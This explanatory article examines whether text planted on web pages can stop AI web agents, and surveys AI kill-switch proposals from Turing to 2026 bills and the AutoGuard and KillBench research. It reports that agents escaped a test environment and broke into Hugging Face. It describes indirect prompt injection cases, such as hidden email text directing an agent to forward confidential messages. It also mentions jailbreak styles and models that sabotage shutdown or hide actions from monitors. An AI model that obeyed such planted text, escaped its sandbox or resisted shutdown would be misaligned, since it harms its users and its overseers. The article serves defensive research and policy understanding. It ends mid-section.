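# Can a Web Page Stop an AI Agent? Stop Signals in Web Content and the Idea of an AI Kill Switch

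## What a web agent reads, and what it would mean to stop it

A web agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open web pages, click, type and carry out a task over many steps. The person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task is its operator. The model chooses each step based on the information in front of it, much of which comes from the pages it visits. A website's owner therefore has some influence over other people's agents, and might be able to halt a harmful one by placing the right text on a page. Content placed for this purpose is a stop signal. Researchers have proposed it as one form of AI kill switch, meaning a way to halt a running system immediately, independent of its normal shutdown. How well the name fits depends on how an agent takes in a page, and on what a kill switch does in the machinery the term comes from.

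### One agent, one task

Suppose the organiser of a linguistics conference wants to invite speakers from a nearby university. She tells an agent to find the linguists on the university's website and list their names, fields and email addresses.

The model cannot open a website by itself. A program around it, called a harness, opens pages and clicks links. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A web agent runs on the same cycle, with a browser among its tools. The harness first combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the operator's request into a prompt. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the first reply will be a tool call, in effect "open the university's home page". The harness opens the page,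 adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The next reply might be a click on "Departments", then a click on "Staff". The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. The harness treats this as the end of the work and shows the message to the organiser.

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) prints the standing instructions of one web agent. According to those instructions, the model receives a record of its own earlier thoughts and actions, an outline of the current page, and a screenshot with numbered elements.

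The harness appends a rendering of the page, and renderings differ a good deal. HTML, the markup language of web pages, is long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a single form field, for a weight in kilograms, that takes more than a hundred lines of HTML. Many harnesses therefore send the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline that browsers also provide to screen readers, in which the same field needs only a few lines. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints an old Wikipedia front page in both forms. A link that sits among tags and attributes in the HTML appears in the tree as one numbered entry with its role, its label and a note that it can be clicked.

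Other agents work from screenshots. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), such an agent may have to scroll before it can select a button low on the page, while one that works from the HTML or the tree may have the button in its text from the start. Some tools skip the browser. Anthropic's web fetch tool retrieves a page's full text but does not support pages that scripts assemble on the fly. In a newer version, Anthropic's Claude models can write code to filter a page before loading it. Two agents that visit the same staff page may therefore receive different text.

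Whatever gets through joins the context, which is all the text a model can see when it chooses its next step. Bolin explains that in Codex each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so a page opened at the third step is normally still there at the ninth. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls and fill the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call. To avoid this, Codex replaces the context with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold. After that, a page from early in the task may remain only in condensed form.

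### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the organiser's request and the university's staff page as parts of one continuous text. Items in that text can be labelled. In OpenAI's interface, every item of the initial prompt has a role, and system and developer messages rank above the user's. But these labels only indicate how much weight an item should have. Ordinary software keeps code and data strictly apart, whereas an agent's context combines them with no enforced boundary, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

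In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. A programmer can pass a customer's entry to a database so that the database engine will never run it as a command, but there is no equivalent for a language model. Developers can mark which parts of the text are data and train the model to give instructions priority over data that looks like instructions. David C regards these measures as an overlay on the underlying technology and doubts that anyone will close the gap completely. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the situation with the old telephone network, where control tones travelled on the same line as voices and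 a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. The telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel.

Indirect prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. It happens when text that an agent's operator did not write, in a page, file or message, changes what the agent does. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model does. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023, describes this as a mismatch of authority, because the author of the text has no legitimate standing to direct the system but directs it anyway. A stop signal works the same way. It reaches the model as one more passage that the operator did not write, though a defender wrote it to halt the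 agent.

Site owners already address machine readers in this way. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-facing servers, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. About 70 per cent were in parts of the page, or of the data sent with it, that a browser never displays. Many were defensive. Roughly 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and 3,100 were meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves.

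Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction, and the models mostly ignored the instruction. They followed it in 3.9 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received the HTML or a structured snapshot, which preserve signs that the text was hidden. The trials tested summaries rather than full agent runs, and used instructions already on the sites, so models might follow carefully designed text more often. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model will act on a sentence just because the sentence is in its context.

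### Refusals and provider filters

An agent's run can also end early without the page causing it. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful tasks by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. If somebody asked the agent to gather the linguists' home addresses for a harassment campaign, a model with good safety training would probably decline in a sentence or two. This refusal is ordinary output, and it ends the run because it contains no tool call.

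A provider filter is a check that the company serving the model runs outside the model, and it can block or end a session. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this kind of filter from Claude's own refusals. When Claude declines, the developer receives an ordinary text response. Anthropic also runs classifiers, which are separate programs that look for policy violations. If a classifier detects a violation in the stream, the response stops and carries a machine-readable code, confusingly named "refusal". The developer must then reset the conversation, because continuing it unchanged leads to further refusals. Anthropic also uses classifiers in its browser agent to scan untrusted content as it enters the context and flag suspected injections.

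Whether the model refuses or the company's filter cuts it off, the university sees only that the requests stop. Safety training is stored in a model's parameters, so every copy starts with it. But when the maker publishes the parameters, as with an open-weight model, anyone who has a copy can alter it. Uncensored models are ones that people have altered until they no longer refuse harmful requests. A filter runs on the company's servers, where it can end a session even if the model was going along with a harmful task, but it doesn't affect copies run elsewhere. An experimenter who sees an agent halt at a stop signal therefore still has to find out whether the model stopped or the company's filter cut it off.

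### What an emergency stop does

Kill switches come from machinery. An ordinary shutdown stops a machine's parts in order and without damage. An emergency stop gives up both for speed, and designers make it simple enough for a panicking worker or a bystander to use. They commonly wire the button so that the machine runs only while current flows through it, which means a broken wire also stops the machine. A dead man's switch works even if nobody notices the danger or presses anything. For example, a boater clips a cord to his life jacket, and if he falls overboard, the cord pulls the switch and stops the engine.

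These devices are dependable because they cut off something the machine cannot run without, such as its current or fuel, and so do not need its cooperation. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, describe the ability to halt a process as a property of the environment it runs in rather than of the process. This is obvious for a saw, but some ways of stopping an agent depend on the agent's own choice of what to do next.

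Other ways of stopping an agent work regardless of what the model would have done next, which makes them the closest counterpart to the button on the factory wall. Every turn of the loop needs a new reply from the model and a harness to carry it out, so the service that runs the agent can stop it by withholding either. The company that serves the model can cut off the account, or its filter can end the session. The operator can also close the program. Anthropic tells users of its browser agent to stop the task immediately if the agent visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information.

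An agent can also stop because of the model's own dispositions. The most familiar is refusal. A broader one is corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown from those entitled to order it. The pages, files and tool results an agent reads can also make it stop. Lee and colleagues call this an external kill switch, and anyone who controls what the agent reads can install one without access to the model or its servers.

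A stop signal is part of the web content an agent reads, and it usually works only if the model reads the text and is disposed to comply. It is more like a warning notice on a power saw than a switch that cuts the saw's power. A website's owner can also use measures that don't need the agent's cooperation, such as having the server refuse its requests, but these only keep the agent off that website and don't prevent it from continuing on others.

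### Whom one might want to stop

Which of these means can help depends on who is behind the agent. Suppose a fraudster gives his agent the same instruction as the conference organiser, because he wants the linguists' addresses to send them deceptive emails. He won't stop the agent himself. If he uses a company's model, the company may intervene if it can tell what he is doing. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company can intervene and the university can act only through its own pages, which is why the idea of a stop signal has the most appeal in this case.

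An agent can also go wrong when its operator means well. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains hidden text that directs the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The user would want the agent stopped, but he is waiting for his drafts and doesn't see this happening, so a stop from elsewhere would help him.

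An agent can also be wrongly suspected. The conference organiser's agent opens the same pages as the fraudster's, in the same order, and copies the same addresses. The two differ in the purpose of the person who typed the instruction, which the university's server has no record of. The organiser's agent is benign, meaning that it is doing a legitimate task for its operator, so nothing is gained by halting it and the task is lost. A stop signal that halted every agent that read it would cause this loss whenever a benign agent read the page.

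### Delivery and compliance

A stop signal works only if it reaches the agent (delivery) and the agent halts after reading it (compliance). Lee and colleagues treat these two stages separately.

Say the university puts a stop signal in the footer of its staff page. One agent works from screenshots, finds all the addresses near the top and never scrolls down. Another finds the addresses in a search result and never opens the staff page. A third receives the page as HTML, but the page is too long for it to process. In the trials of Khodayari and colleagues, about a fifth of the runs on HTML ended in an error, which they attributed to the size of the context window. Delivery failed in all three cases, so better wording would not have helped. A fourth agent has the footer in context, through its accessibility tree, but keeps copying addresses. This is a failure of compliance, which moving the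 text to the top of the page would not fix because the agent has already received it.

The university cannot easily distinguish these cases using its logs, but anyone measuring stop signals has to. KillBench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built, ensures that every agent that has not already refused receives the signal, so it measures only compliance. On a real website, the share of agents that halt is the share that receive the signal multiplied by the share of those that comply. If eight agents in ten receive it and half of those comply, four in ten halt. The other six keep running, including the two that never received the signal. By contrast, a dead man's switch stops the engine when the connection is lost.

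## Proposals to switch AI off, from 1951 to 2026

The idea of an emergency stop for thinking machines is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Scientists, lawmakers and companies have returned to it many times since 1951, but have disagreed about who should control the switch and what it should cut off. In the earliest version, someone near the computer turns off the power.

### The power supply and the clock

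Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, mentioned the idea in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC radio talk of May 1951. He supposed that machines might one day think better than people do. He suggested that we might still keep them in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he expected that we would even then "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

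Turing's subject here was human pride more than safety. He mentioned the switch in half a sentence, as a concession, and did not say who would choose the strategic moments. In 1951 he hardly needed to, because a computer was a roomful of equipment and its operators could walk over to the power supply. He assumed that the machine was in one place, that its operators could reach the power, and that they would notice in time that they should cut it. Researchers asked much later whether a clever machine would let them. Copies of a language model today may run in several data centres and on private computers, so there may be no single supply to cut.

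In May 1960, *Science* published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The article challenged the assumption that people would have time to intervene. Wiener noted that learning machines were already surprising their makers, as when a program learned to beat its own programmer at draughts. He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but they may do so only after it has finished its work. They may then lose effective control of it through "the very slowness of our human actions", like a driver whose car hits a wall before he reacts. Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can gather the facts and step in, people had better be sure that they gave it the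 purpose they really want.

Without proposing a switch, Wiener had found a condition that every switch has to meet: somebody must learn of the harm and act before it is complete. This can be hard with a web agent. The fraudster's agent only has to copy a list of addresses and send it to him, and stopping it after that achieves nothing.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. That may be a fair answer to fears of rebellion, but it does not address the point about speed, since a car has no will either and can still crash before its driver can stop it.

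### A button on the robot

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123. Most of the resolution concerns liability, such as who should pay when a self-driving car injures someone. An annex contains a model licence for designers, which says they should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives".

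The user would press this switch to stop a robot. The word "obvious" makes sense for a robot, because someone in the same room can see the button, but much less sense for software that visits a stranger's website from a server in another country. The second phrase, about design objectives, also leaves designers a good deal of room, since they are the ones who know what those objectives are. The licence was not binding. Parliament has to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation, and the Commission did not make the licence law.

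### Four proposals from 2024

By 2024 the worry had moved from robots to large AI models, and four quite different switches appeared within the year.

One place to put an off switch is in the hardware. Training and running the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to govern than software or data because they are "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and come from a handful of suppliers. Among many other options, the paper discusses chips that work only under a valid digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically and the chip's maker would administer. If the licence lapsed, or the regulator withdrew it after an abuse, the chip would slow down or stop, and so would any model running on it.

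Of all the proposals, this is the closest to cutting the power, because the model's own dispositions make no difference to it. It assumes that the mechanism is built into the chip, so it would not work on chips already sold without it, and that the regulator can tell which chips are doing the harm. An attacker who gained control of the licensing system could also disable other people's computers. Sastry and colleagues present it as an option to study and warn that clumsy controls on computing power carry risks for "privacy, economic impacts, and centralization of power". They also recommend excluding small-scale computing, so the scheme would not cover a fraudster with one good graphics card.

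In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and, if it could not keep the risks below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitment applies to building and releasing models. It contains no procedure for halting an agent that is already at work on someone's website, although some newspapers called it a kill switch. Each company sets its own thresholds, measures the risk and decides whether to stop, and the text provides no penalty if it does not. The arrangement therefore depends on the company's willingness to act against its commercial interest and its ability to see the danger before release.

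The European Union's AI Act, which became law that summer, requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that puts such a system on the market, must design it so that the people who oversee it can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign that oversight to competent people, so an employer who screens applications with such software would have someone on staff who can stop it.

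The phrase about a safe state requires an orderly finish, which an emergency stop usually does not provide. This is probably easy for software that ranks applications, since a half-ranked pile harms nobody, but harder for an agent halfway through a bank transfer. The article also relies on the overseer watching and understanding what he sees quickly enough, so Wiener's example of the driver still applies. It covers only high-risk uses, so a general-purpose browsing agent that collects email addresses would not fall under it merely because it is an agent. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not yet apply.

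California's legislature went furthest in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which the bill defined as ending the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer". Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had a similar duty for the resources their customers used. The developer would have decided when to shut a model down, but would have had to write down the conditions for doing so in advance.

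The switch covered only copies "controlled by a developer". An earlier draft had alarmed publishers of open-weight models, who cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so the legislature narrowed the duty. The narrower duty was feasible, but it excluded every copy outside the developer's control, whether published or stolen.

Much of the industry still fought the bill. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, were among the critics who complained of "technically infeasible requirements", according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then asked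 a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report did not mention a kill switch (Jackson, 2025), and for about a year the idea had no official backer in California.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The idea of an AI kill switch came back because of a break-in at Hugging Face. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had left a test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the platform's systems. The federal government had some means to act, since a federal order in June had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, but no statute set out when an official could have a model shut down. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to do so.

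The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules for a small group of companies. A company is covered if it offers others access to an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, and if it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. It would have to be able to do four things:

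- "Stop inference", which means stopping the model from producing replies
- Terminate users' access
- Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- Shut the technology down

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, he may order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. He must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's parameters and records, so a shutdown does not delete the model. It must also notify users where it can and confirm that it has carried out the order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order stands in the meantime, and the request fails if he does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost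 it up to $20 million a day.

An official would decide when to use this switch, and the company's engineers would carry out the order. Homeland Security would get no access to the developers' servers and no button of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. This arrangement assumes that the company still controls the machines on which the model runs and that the order comes soon enough. The company has fifteen days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary can act before the report arrives, but only if he learns of the incident some other way. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power to end an intrusion immediately.

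The bill's definition of a covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes cases with no damage, such as a system that sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitor, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers the email agent from the previous section, because neither Anthropic nor the user intended it to forward confidential messages when it read hidden text in an email. Every successful indirect prompt injection against a covered company's agent might then be a reportable incident, and only the requirement that the response be proportionate would keep it small.

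The fraudster's agent, by contrast, does exactly what he intends, so there has been no loss of control, and a stolen address list comes nowhere near $100 million. The third item on the list does apply to him. It would require companies to be able to suspend an account that poses a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service, so a fraudster who rents a covered company's model could lose access to it. Suspending his account would also leave the conference organiser's agent running, whereas stopping inference for the whole model would not.

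The bill is narrow in one respect, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that breach. One could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that are breaking into another company's servers have left any such environment. But the bill covers companies because of technology they make available to third parties, which makes the argument harder for an unreleased model. The sponsors may have meant to protect safety testing from penalties, which would be sensible, but as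 drafted the exception could exempt the kind of event they were reacting to.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants a vote in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Lieu may have a better chance of passing the bill in the new Congress, because House Democrats will set the chamber's agenda from January and elected him chair of their caucus in November.

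### One objection in the Senate

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler version, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which Kennedy called "basically an emergency shut-off" in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The main difference from the House bill is that companies would decide when to use the switch, as they would have under SB 1047, and no official could order them to use it. Kennedy's worst case was a model that improves itself until people can no longer control it, and his bill relies on the developer of such a model to notice the danger and be willing to stop a product it sells.

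On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), he feared that an open-ended mandate would spread to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause more delay.

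Paul's question about scope is reasonable, since a law that covers everything "advanced" has to define the word. The House bill sets thresholds for cost and revenue instead, which will leave out smaller systems, including any that are cheap but dangerous. Newsom had complained of the same problem with smaller systems in 2024.

The objection blocked the faster route, but the bill could still go through committee. Few expected it to do so quickly. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed it beside a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill by Josh Hawley, none of which had a date for a vote. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Like the House bill, Kennedy's will lapse on 3 January unless Congress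 passes it first.

President Donald Trump opposes such proposals. In September he denied that AI safety was a serious concern and wrote that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* reported. He believes more guardrails would make the United States lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he added. His claim about government power implies that a switch of some kind already exists and that he controls it. Prosecutors and regulators can create difficulties for a company, but a prosecution normally follows the harm, often by months or years, so it does badly on Wiener's test.

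### California tries again

On 18 September, two days after the failure in the Senate, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order required state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible (The Korea Times, 2026, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*). It did not mandate a switch, although some headlines said California had done so.

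Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that Newsom also wanted experts to consider having an independent organisation verify on an ongoing basis that the switch works. A factory that never tests its emergency stops cannot know whether they still work, and a procedure for shutting down a model that serves millions of users through many data centres is surely more likely to fail on first use than a red button is. The House bill requires an audit after a company has carried out an emergency order, which is too late to find a faulty switch before it is needed.

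The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper on computing power. According to the summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

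UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of AI. Their order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it when the danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what happened.

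California's officials could act on a threat, whereas the House bill requires the Secretary to find that an incident has already occurred, even if it is only an act of concealment. The report also recommends that companies disclose critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current fifteen days. Both changes would help officials act sooner. But officials would be acting on forecasts, some of which will be wrong. A mistaken order would take a working model away from everyone who relies on it, even if only until a court stepped in.

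The recommendations are not binding, and California does not yet have such a shutdown power. Legislators have been able to introduce bills since they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly decide whether to sign or veto them. Congress could also limit what the state may do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would in its original form bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and California's plan depends on both. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but she had not published the text by late November.

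### Whom the texts bind

Every law and bill in this history places its duties on companies or organisations that develop, sell, host or use AI systems. SB 1047 addressed developers and the owners of computing clusters. Article 14 addresses providers, and through them the deployers who must staff the oversight. The House bill covers companies that offer a model as a service, Kennedy's bill covers sellers, and California's recommendations concern developers. These companies can carry out the measures named, such as stopping inference or closing an account, on their own equipment. None of the measures depends on an agent complying with text it reads on a website.

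Article 14 comes closest to allowing a stop signal in web content, because "a similar procedure" could mean many things. A deployer might satisfy the article with a typed command that the system treats as an order to stop. But that command would come from the person assigned to oversee the system, through a channel built for that purpose, and the law requires that the system actually halt. Text on a third party's page lacks that person's authority and doesn't guarantee that the system will halt.

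Legislating this way makes sense because a government can fine a company but not an agent. However, it does little about a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. SB 1047 would not have covered his copy of the model. The House bill would not cover him either, because he has neither customers nor half a billion dollars in revenue from the model. He would also control any stop button required under Article 14. The university whose staff page he is copying could report him to the police, but none of these texts gives a website's owner a role in stopping the agent while it is on the site.

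## The case that text in its surroundings can stop an agent

A website's owner chooses the words a visiting agent reads there, but cannot cut the agent's power, close its operator's account or retrain its model. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, argue that the right words can stop many harmful agents in the middle of a task. Tracebit, a security firm, makes a similar claim about agents that break into companies' cloud accounts, and both groups have tested the idea.

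### What a defender controls

Tebit sells canaries, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that no legitimate user has a reason to read. If anyone reads one, the owner gets an alert. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) explains why the firm came to think that an alert was not enough. In its earlier tests, the strongest AI agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes. Someone then had to notice the alert, understand it and contain the attack while the agent kept working. This is Wiener's problem of the driver who reacts too late. Text planted beforehand avoids this delay because it takes effect when the agent reads it, without waiting for a person to respond.

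Tracebit also found that agents were much less likely to do the worst damage if their prompt warned them that they might be facing deception. Defenders cannot use this finding directly because, as Cox points out, they do not write the attacker's prompts. However, the files and pages that defenders write also enter the agent's context.

The weakness behind indirect prompt injection also supports the argument. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), most security researchers share David C's doubt that anyone will remove this weakness. If they are right, attackers cannot fully protect their own agents from planted text either, and the university could sometimes stop the fraudster's agent through the same flaw that endangers the conference organiser's. However, an attacker who plants text on a thousand pages may be content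 if it works once, whereas the university needs its text to work on the agent that is visiting now. The flaw might still be too unreliable to serve as a defence, so the case depends on measured halt rates.

If those rates are high enough, the approach works even against a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. The university needs no special equipment and does not have to identify him. Lee and Park add that even an attacker who prepares for stop signals must spend more on every page, which hurts anyone whose scheme depends on visiting thousands of pages cheaply.

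### Orders and reasons

A stop signal can be a direct order to the agent to halt. Such an order usually imitates a message from someone the model is supposed to obey, such as the company that serves it. If the model accepts the order, it stops, whether or not it would otherwise have refused the task.

A stop signal can also give the model a reason to judge its task illegitimate. Lee and Park describe a safety-trained model as having two goals, to carry out the user's request and to follow its safety rules. When the two plainly conflict, the rules take priority and the model refuses. People who want harmful work done therefore word their requests to hide the conflict. The fraudster might tell his agent that he is compiling a directory for a research project. Nothing in the context contradicts him until the agent opens the staff page, where the university can state that its staff have not agreed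 to let anyone collect their addresses. That statement reveals the conflict, and the model's safety training can then lead it to refuse.

An order works only if the model gives the page authority it does not have, and AI companies train their models not to do that. A reason can lead the model to stop even if it treats the page purely as information, but only if the model weighs whether its task is legitimate. A signal can combine the two. The most successful text from Lee and Park's search asserts that nobody has authorised the agent's work and also orders the agent to refuse.

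### How AutoGuard searches for a signal

The university does not know which model will visit its site or how the operator has worded the task, so it needs one text that stops most agents. AutoGuard is Lee and Park's automated method for finding such a text.

The search starts with a language model, GPT-5.1 in the first experiments, writing a candidate text meant to halt one particular model given one style of harmful request. People have used all ten styles, such as role play, to get harmful requests past a model's safety training. The software places the text in a web page and lets the agent attempt its task. Another language model reads the agent's response and decides whether the agent refused. If it did, the text goes into a library. If not, GPT-5.1 receives a report of the failure and revises the text.

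A text in the library has worked at least once, but perhaps only on one model and one style of request. To find the text that works best overall, Lee and Park treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know the odds of each machine must divide his coins between machines he has hardly tried and the one that has paid best so far. Here the machines are the candidate texts, and the coins are test runs, which take time and money. The EXP3-IX algorithm gives each candidate a probability of being chosen and adjusts it according to the results. Because the choice remains random, a good candidate with an unlucky start can still be tested again.

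In each round, the algorithm picks one candidate and tests it in ten runs. These cover every style of request once and each of five models twice, paired at random. The candidate earns a reward for each run:

reward = s × (1 + α × D_model + β × D_style)

Here s is 1 if the agent refuses and 0 if it does not. D_model is the share of earlier attempts to stop that model that failed, D_style is the same share for that style of request, and α and β set the weight of each share. A candidate therefore scores more for stopping agents that are harder to stop. If α and β are both 0.5, a success scores 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 when D_model is 80 per cent and D_style is 60 per cent, but only 1.1 when both shares are 10 per cent.

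The algorithm averages the ten rewards, rescales the average to between 0 and 1, and updates the probabilities. By default it does this for 500 rounds, or 5,000 test runs, and then selects the candidate with the highest average reward. A defender can repeat the search when new models appear. The reward does not penalise a text that would also halt a benign agent.

### Results from February 2026

Lee and Park tested the winning texts on three websites they had built: a university with invented staff records, a news portal, and a site with harmless security flaws. The agents' tasks were to collect personal data, write divisive comments or look for the flaws. Lee and Park wrote 900 harmful requests, using 600 for the search and keeping 300 for the test. They ran the agents on GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and an uncensored version of Llama 3.3. On most pages,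 the signal was at the start of the text, readable by software but hidden from human visitors.

Without a signal, the agents explicitly refused in 13.2 per cent of runs and achieved their harmful goal in 78 per cent. With AutoGuard's text, they refused in 80.9 per cent and achieved that goal in 9.1 per cent. Texts written by hand did far worse, with refusals in 20.9 per cent of runs for a simple order to refuse and 22.3 per cent for a legal warning.

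In the remaining tenth of the AutoGuard runs, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. GPT-5.1 often behaved this way when its task was to find security flaws. It refused in only 37 per cent of those runs, but its success rate fell from 46 per cent to zero because it discussed security in general terms without attacking the site. This protects the site but is not quite a kill switch, since the agent has not declined the task and could continue it elsewhere.

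Some smaller experiments made the conditions more realistic. With GPT-4o, the signal worked about equally well at the start, middle or end of the page. The same model refused in at least about 97 per cent of runs when it read real pages from three American computer science departments and three news organisations. Lee and Park added the signal to the text on its way to the agent, without altering the sites themselves. They suspect that a warning has more effect on a site the model recognises, but they did not test this. They also tested Browser Use, a commercial agent framework, with GPT-5.1 and a signal visible on the screen. The agent's success rate fell from 94 per cent to zero at collecting personal data, and from 88 to 48 per cent at writing divisive comments.

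These results are strong but come from favourable conditions. The requests in the main test were new, but five of its six models were apparently the ones used to tune AutoGuard's text. Lee and Park also assumed an attacker who does not know that the signal exists. The February figures therefore show that a defender can tune a text to halt particular models, but they are weaker evidence about how well this would work on future models.

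### KillBench

In a revision of the paper, written with Kim and retitled *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee and Park set a harder test. Its benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 harmful tasks in eight scenarios. Three scenarios come from the February version. The other five (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from SafeArena, an earlier safety test for web agents.

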